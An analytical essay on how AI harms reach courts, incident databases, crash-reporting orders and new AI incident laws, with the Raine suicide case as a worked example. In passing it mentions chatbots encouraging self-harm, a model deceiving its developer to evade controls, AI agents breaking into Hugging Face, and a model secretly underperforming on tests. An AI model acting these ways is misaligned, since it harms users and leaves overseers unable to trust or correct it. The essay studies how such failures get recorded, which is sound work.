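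Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general has asked the Delaware bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company may sell its data. Deleting the conversations would protect users, but it would also destroy the best evidence of how often the chatbots encouraged self-harm, unless the court first had an independent expert take and study a de-identified sample.

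### Which harms have reached court

Deaths and serious injuries should dominate the lawsuits over AI products if class waivers hide small, widespread losses. The injury suits fit this prediction well. Some involve suicides and delusions, and Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes one in which a man says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

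But users have also brought several suits over small losses. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting outside companies read users' conversations. Other suits concern Grok's subscription charges, children's data and the effect of Microsoft's cloud deal on ChatGPT users. So a simple version of the prediction, that small claims never reach court, is wrong.

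These smaller suits mostly challenge how the companies handle data or charge for their products. Suits over small losses from wrong answers are much harder to find. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a suit over wrong answers, but the owner's loss may not have been small. ChatGPT's mistakes about taxes or refund deadlines must have cost some users $60, and almost none of them seem to have sued.

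Class waivers are only one possible reason. Some privacy laws set a fixed payment for each violation, such as the $5,000 in one of the suits against OpenAI, so a lawyer doesn't have to prove what each user lost. There is no such payment for a wrong tax answer, so each user would have to show what they asked, that they relied on the answer, and that it cost them money. That makes a class action difficult even without a waiver. Many users would also have to explain why they ignored the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

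The eight states' complaints mention poor tax advice. An attorney general can sue over losses too small for any one user to pursue, and can ask OpenAI to count how often they happened.

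## What incident databases and reporting laws capture

Anyone can submit a news story or court filing about harm from an AI system to an incident database. They don't have to sue first, and an arbitration clause can't stop them. Mandatory incident reports can also reveal failures that no journalist has heard of, because companies must file them regardless of press coverage. Both sources can show that something went wrong, but they are much worse at showing how often it happens, which is what someone looking for a systemic failure most needs to know.

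### What counts as an incident

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, usually a news article. An incident is a single event, which an editor describes in a short entry with the reports attached. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the database's total at 6,173 reports in May. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incidents from May through July, which brought the incident numbering to 1618. The database therefore holds about four reports per incident.

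*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to consider: whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped cause it, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether at least one source supports the account. Editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, so incident titles often include words like "reportedly" and "allegedly".

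Under these rules, if a chatbot confused pounds with kilograms when calculating a dose and a child fell ill, the case would count as an incident provided a newspaper covered it. If the parent noticed the error and didn't give the dose, editors would usually classify the case as a product error or an "issue", their term for a hazard without a qualifying event. A study showing that the chatbot made this mistake in 2 percent of conversations would also be an issue, because it describes a pattern without identifying specific events. A single poorly documented injury can therefore enter the incident list more easily than a carefully measured systemic failure.

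If the same system harms a second person in a similar way for similar reasons, the database's editors can record the case as a "variant" under the first incident instead of giving it a separate entry. A reader who opens the first entry can see the repetition, but someone who only counts incidents will miss it.

### The OECD's monitor and the MIT tracker

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection with much less human editing. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events about AI into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could, and discard the rest. Another model writes the titles and summaries. The OECD doesn't verify the articles.

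The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 17,629 two months earlier, an increase of roughly 23 a day. It is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, partly because it accepts much more. On two days in November, it added three entries that were not failures of an AI system: United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, a Federal Reserve survey of financial risks, and a robot startup that failed to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a home. The monitor's model classified the startup as a hazard because the company planned to build military robots.

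The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It doesn't collect incidents of its own, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. Two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated how serious each harm was. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models then matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging for the models, though ten incidents is a very small sample. The ratings themselves look less reliable, since even careful readers of the same reports often disagreed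 about how bad the harm was.

Better software can't supply facts that news articles leave out. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable. A reporter seldom knows which version of a model produced an answer or whether the company had seen the problem in testing. Atherton and McGregor add that the database probably overrepresents famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and underrepresents harm inside private organizations. For example, bookkeeping software that pays some bills twice has little chance of being included unless a journalist reports on it.

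### Why a rising total is not a failure rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly *U* × *p* × *r*, where *U* is the number of times people use a system, *p* is the failure rate per use, and *r* is the share of failures that reach the database. The databases don't record *U* or *r*, so *p* can't be calculated from the number of incidents alone.

Suppose parents ask a chatbot about children's doses a million times in one year, and 2 percent of the answers are wrong. If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a database entry, the database gains 20 entries. The next year parents ask three million times, the company has cut the error rate to 1 percent, and reporters have become interested, so one wrong answer in 500 leads to an entry. The database gains 60 entries that year, three times as many as the year before, although the chatbot is wrong half as often.

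Editors' choices also affect *r*. At least 15 of the 148 incidents Atherton listed came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. This preserved cases that few people abroad would otherwise have found, but Kosovo's share of the list, about a tenth, is not an estimate of its share of the world's AI failures.

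The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This share isn't a failure rate, because it would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

### Crash reports without mileage

A law can raise *r* by requiring companies to report failures whether or not the press finds them. The most established American example for AI is the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the car safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems like Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver pays attention.

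The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash that left a vehicle needing a tow also counts. Reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems are due by the 15th of the following month, though the company can skip some in which another vehicle hit its car and the damage was $1,000 or less.

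Arbitration can't keep these crashes from being reported to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines notice to include customer reports, claims, demands and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't verified them. An injured driver's demand for arbitration can therefore trigger a report, as it can under the older early-warning law for cars.

NHTSA publishes the individual reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three pieces of information as business secrets: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outside engineer would need these details most. Ten crashes with the same software version and similar descriptions would suggest a common fault, but that pattern is hard to see when the details are redacted. TechSpot reports that Tesla redacts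 its accounts heavily, while Waymo releases more complete data.

NHTSA analyst Espeland (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes with an automated driving system engaged between July 2021 and June 2025. NHTSA now expects companies to report about 5,425 such crashes a year, along with about 3,704 Level 2 crashes. It estimated these figures to judge the paperwork burden, though it says the Level 2 figure is in line with the reports it has been receiving. Even if both estimates are accurate, they won't show that the systems have become more dangerous, because robotaxi fleets have grown and the 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies must report.

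Mileage would help researchers calculate crash rates, but the order doesn't require companies to report it. When NHTSA invited comments in 2026, it declined to add each fleet's mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies. The agency can demand mileage in a later investigation. Waymo publishes its own figures, which let researchers calculate a rate, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a result favorable to the company. Tesla once told investors that its robotaxis in Austin had driven about 250,000 miles. With four reported crashes, the rate is one per 62,500 miles, though four crashes are too few for a reliable estimate.

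A company can also look worse in NHTSA's data because it monitors its cars more closely. A company whose cars send it data after every crash will file more reports than one whose cars don't, because the second company may never learn that its software was on. NHTSA's defense of the order is still reasonable. The agency says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and an investigator can use a single bad crash as a reason to demand the company's other records.

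### Reports that few people will read

The newer laws on AI models differ from the crash order in what they cover and, above all, in what they publish.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Specified crashes with driving automation in use | Five days, or the following month for lesser crashes | NHTSA | Individual reports with redactions |
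| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Summary reports from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from the office |
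| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, in practice from December 2027 | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, two for the most widespread cases | National regulators | No routine publication of reports |

SB 53 applies to the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The critical safety incidents it covers include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls counts too, if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A dosing error would almost certainly not qualify even if it hurt hundreds of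 children, because each child would be a separate incident.

The California deadlines in the table come from the National Law Review. An incident report can be very short. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Companies don't have to report how many people the problem affected or how often it had happened before.

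The public can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The first public summary is due in 2027, so there is no official count yet of the reports California has received. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does for pilots, but NASA puts pilots' reports in a public database after removing the names.

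In its first year, the law was too narrow to cover a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, called this gap a mistake. Newsom responded in September with an order telling state agencies to recommend, among other things, expanded incident reporting, as Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Until the legislature changes the definition, a company can still have a serious failure without having to report it to the state.

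Article 73 has a lower threshold than either state law, since one death can be enough. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so in practice it will start on December 2, 2027 for uses like hiring and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty could eventually expose harm that victims can't see, such as a hiring model's unfair rejections, because a company that discovers the fault would have to tell the regulator if it breached fundamental rights. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

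Unlike the laws in the table, a less prominent California law, SB 243, will require companies that run companion chatbots to count events across all their users. Starting in July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. The figures won't show how often a chatbot failed to refer someone who needed help, and it's debatable which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

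### What companies publish about themselves

AI companies have the conversations and know how many there are, so they can calculate rates that nobody else can. In October 2025 OpenAI published a rate for signs of suicidal planning. It also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people a week. No incident database could have produced that number, and nobody could infer it from the 11 chatbot cases in Atherton's three-month list.

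But OpenAI chose the definitions and when to publish, and it had just updated the model and could report an improvement. Outsiders can't rerun the calculation, and no law requires OpenAI to repeat it when the result would look worse.

Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with its six reports of models acting against its intentions. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company withheld such a result.

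Suppose a company's tests show that a model secretly does worse on some tasks than it could. A lawsuit would probably never reveal this, because there would be no injured customer to sue. An incident database would have nothing to record unless the company published the tests. SB 53 would probably require a report only if the model's conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did. To learn of such failures, the public depends mostly on companies' willingness to look for them and on employees who might speak up if the company stayed silent.

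### Testing chatbots from outside

Outside testers don't need the company's cooperation. They write a set of questions, put the same ones to every chatbot and count the wrong answers. Because they choose the number of questions, they can always calculate an error rate.

Suppose testers ask several chatbots 200 questions each about how to vote, and one gets 40 wrong. Its error rate on those questions is 20 percent. The testers can repeat the questions a month later to see whether the company has fixed the problem.

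The company might fairly object that the testers used an interface for software developers, which may lack some of the safeguards that ordinary users get. The testers could answer this objection by repeating the test on the public website.

Testing is better than every other source at revealing faults like wrong answers to voters' questions. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place has little reason to sue, and the AI Incident Database would normally not count a wrong answer that nobody acted on. But a test measures errors only on the testers' questions, and real voters may ask easier or harder ones. It also doesn't show how many voters saw a wrong answer or whether the companies already knew about the problem. Long conversations are much harder to imitate than a question about a registration deadline. A tester could spend weeks pretending to be a suicidal teenager and still not reproduce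 what happened to Adam Raine.

### One death in three kinds of record

The death in the Raine case appears in two databases and a lawsuit, so it shows what each kind of record contributes. The main entry is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025). OpenAI's internal records from discovery are not public, so the last column lists only what they could add.

| | Incident database entry | The family's complaint | What company records could add |
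|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One similar case linked by editors; no count | Counts for one user, such as 377 flagged messages | How many other users had similar conversations |
| Cause | "Overreliance and unsafe use", unintentional | Design choices that encouraged dependence, and weaker safety rules | Tests from before and after each change |
| What OpenAI knew | Allegations in the attached articles | OpenAI rushed the release and loosened its rules on purpose | Whether staff saw the warnings and what they decided |
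| Date | Death on April 11, 2025 | Months of conversations before the death | When OpenAI first learned of the problem |

The entry makes clear what is only alleged, but it gives little indication of how often such incidents occur. Its eight attached reports include two copies of the same BBC story. Editors linked one case, and software that compares wording suggested three other "similar" incidents. These involved a license-plate reader, a security robot that rolled over a child in a mall, and a computer program that dismissed an employee.

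The label for the cause comes from the automated MIT classification, which also lists the risk as "unintentional". The two sides disagree on roughly this point. The family alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules deliberately. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's answer, which lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. A model can't settle this dispute from a few news articles, and researchers who count "unintentional" incidents should know that some of the labels rest on so little evidence.

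The complaint contains much more detail about one user. For example, the family alleges that ChatGPT had information about four earlier suicide attempts, according to Engadget's *The first known AI wrongful death lawsuit accuses OpenAI*. But one side selected these details, and they don't show how many other teenagers had the same experience.

The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for Adam's death. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) appeared the day after his parents sued and presents their claims as allegations. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) appeared in April 2026, when Adam's mother was campaigning for new laws. Its summary states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and failed "to trigger safety protocols". No court had ruled on these claims by then, and the complaint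 alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages. A chart of deaths by month based on the monitor would count this death twice, both times in the wrong month.

The AI Incident Database lists the correct date of death, but it created its entry four and a half months later, on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. Its editors learned of the case when the public did, through the lawsuit and the news coverage of it. Other entries also follow lawsuits, including one about job applicants who say the company Eightfold AI secretly scored them. If these disputes had gone straight to private arbitration, some would probably be missing from the databases as well, although a grieving family could still talk to a reporter.

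More of the evidence in the Raine case may become public. In a December 2025 update to its statement on the case, which the AI Incident Database (2025) preserves, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only a select portion of the chat transcripts under seal. If the court releases the rest, the database's editors could add those transcripts to the entry, and readers could check both sides' quotations against them.
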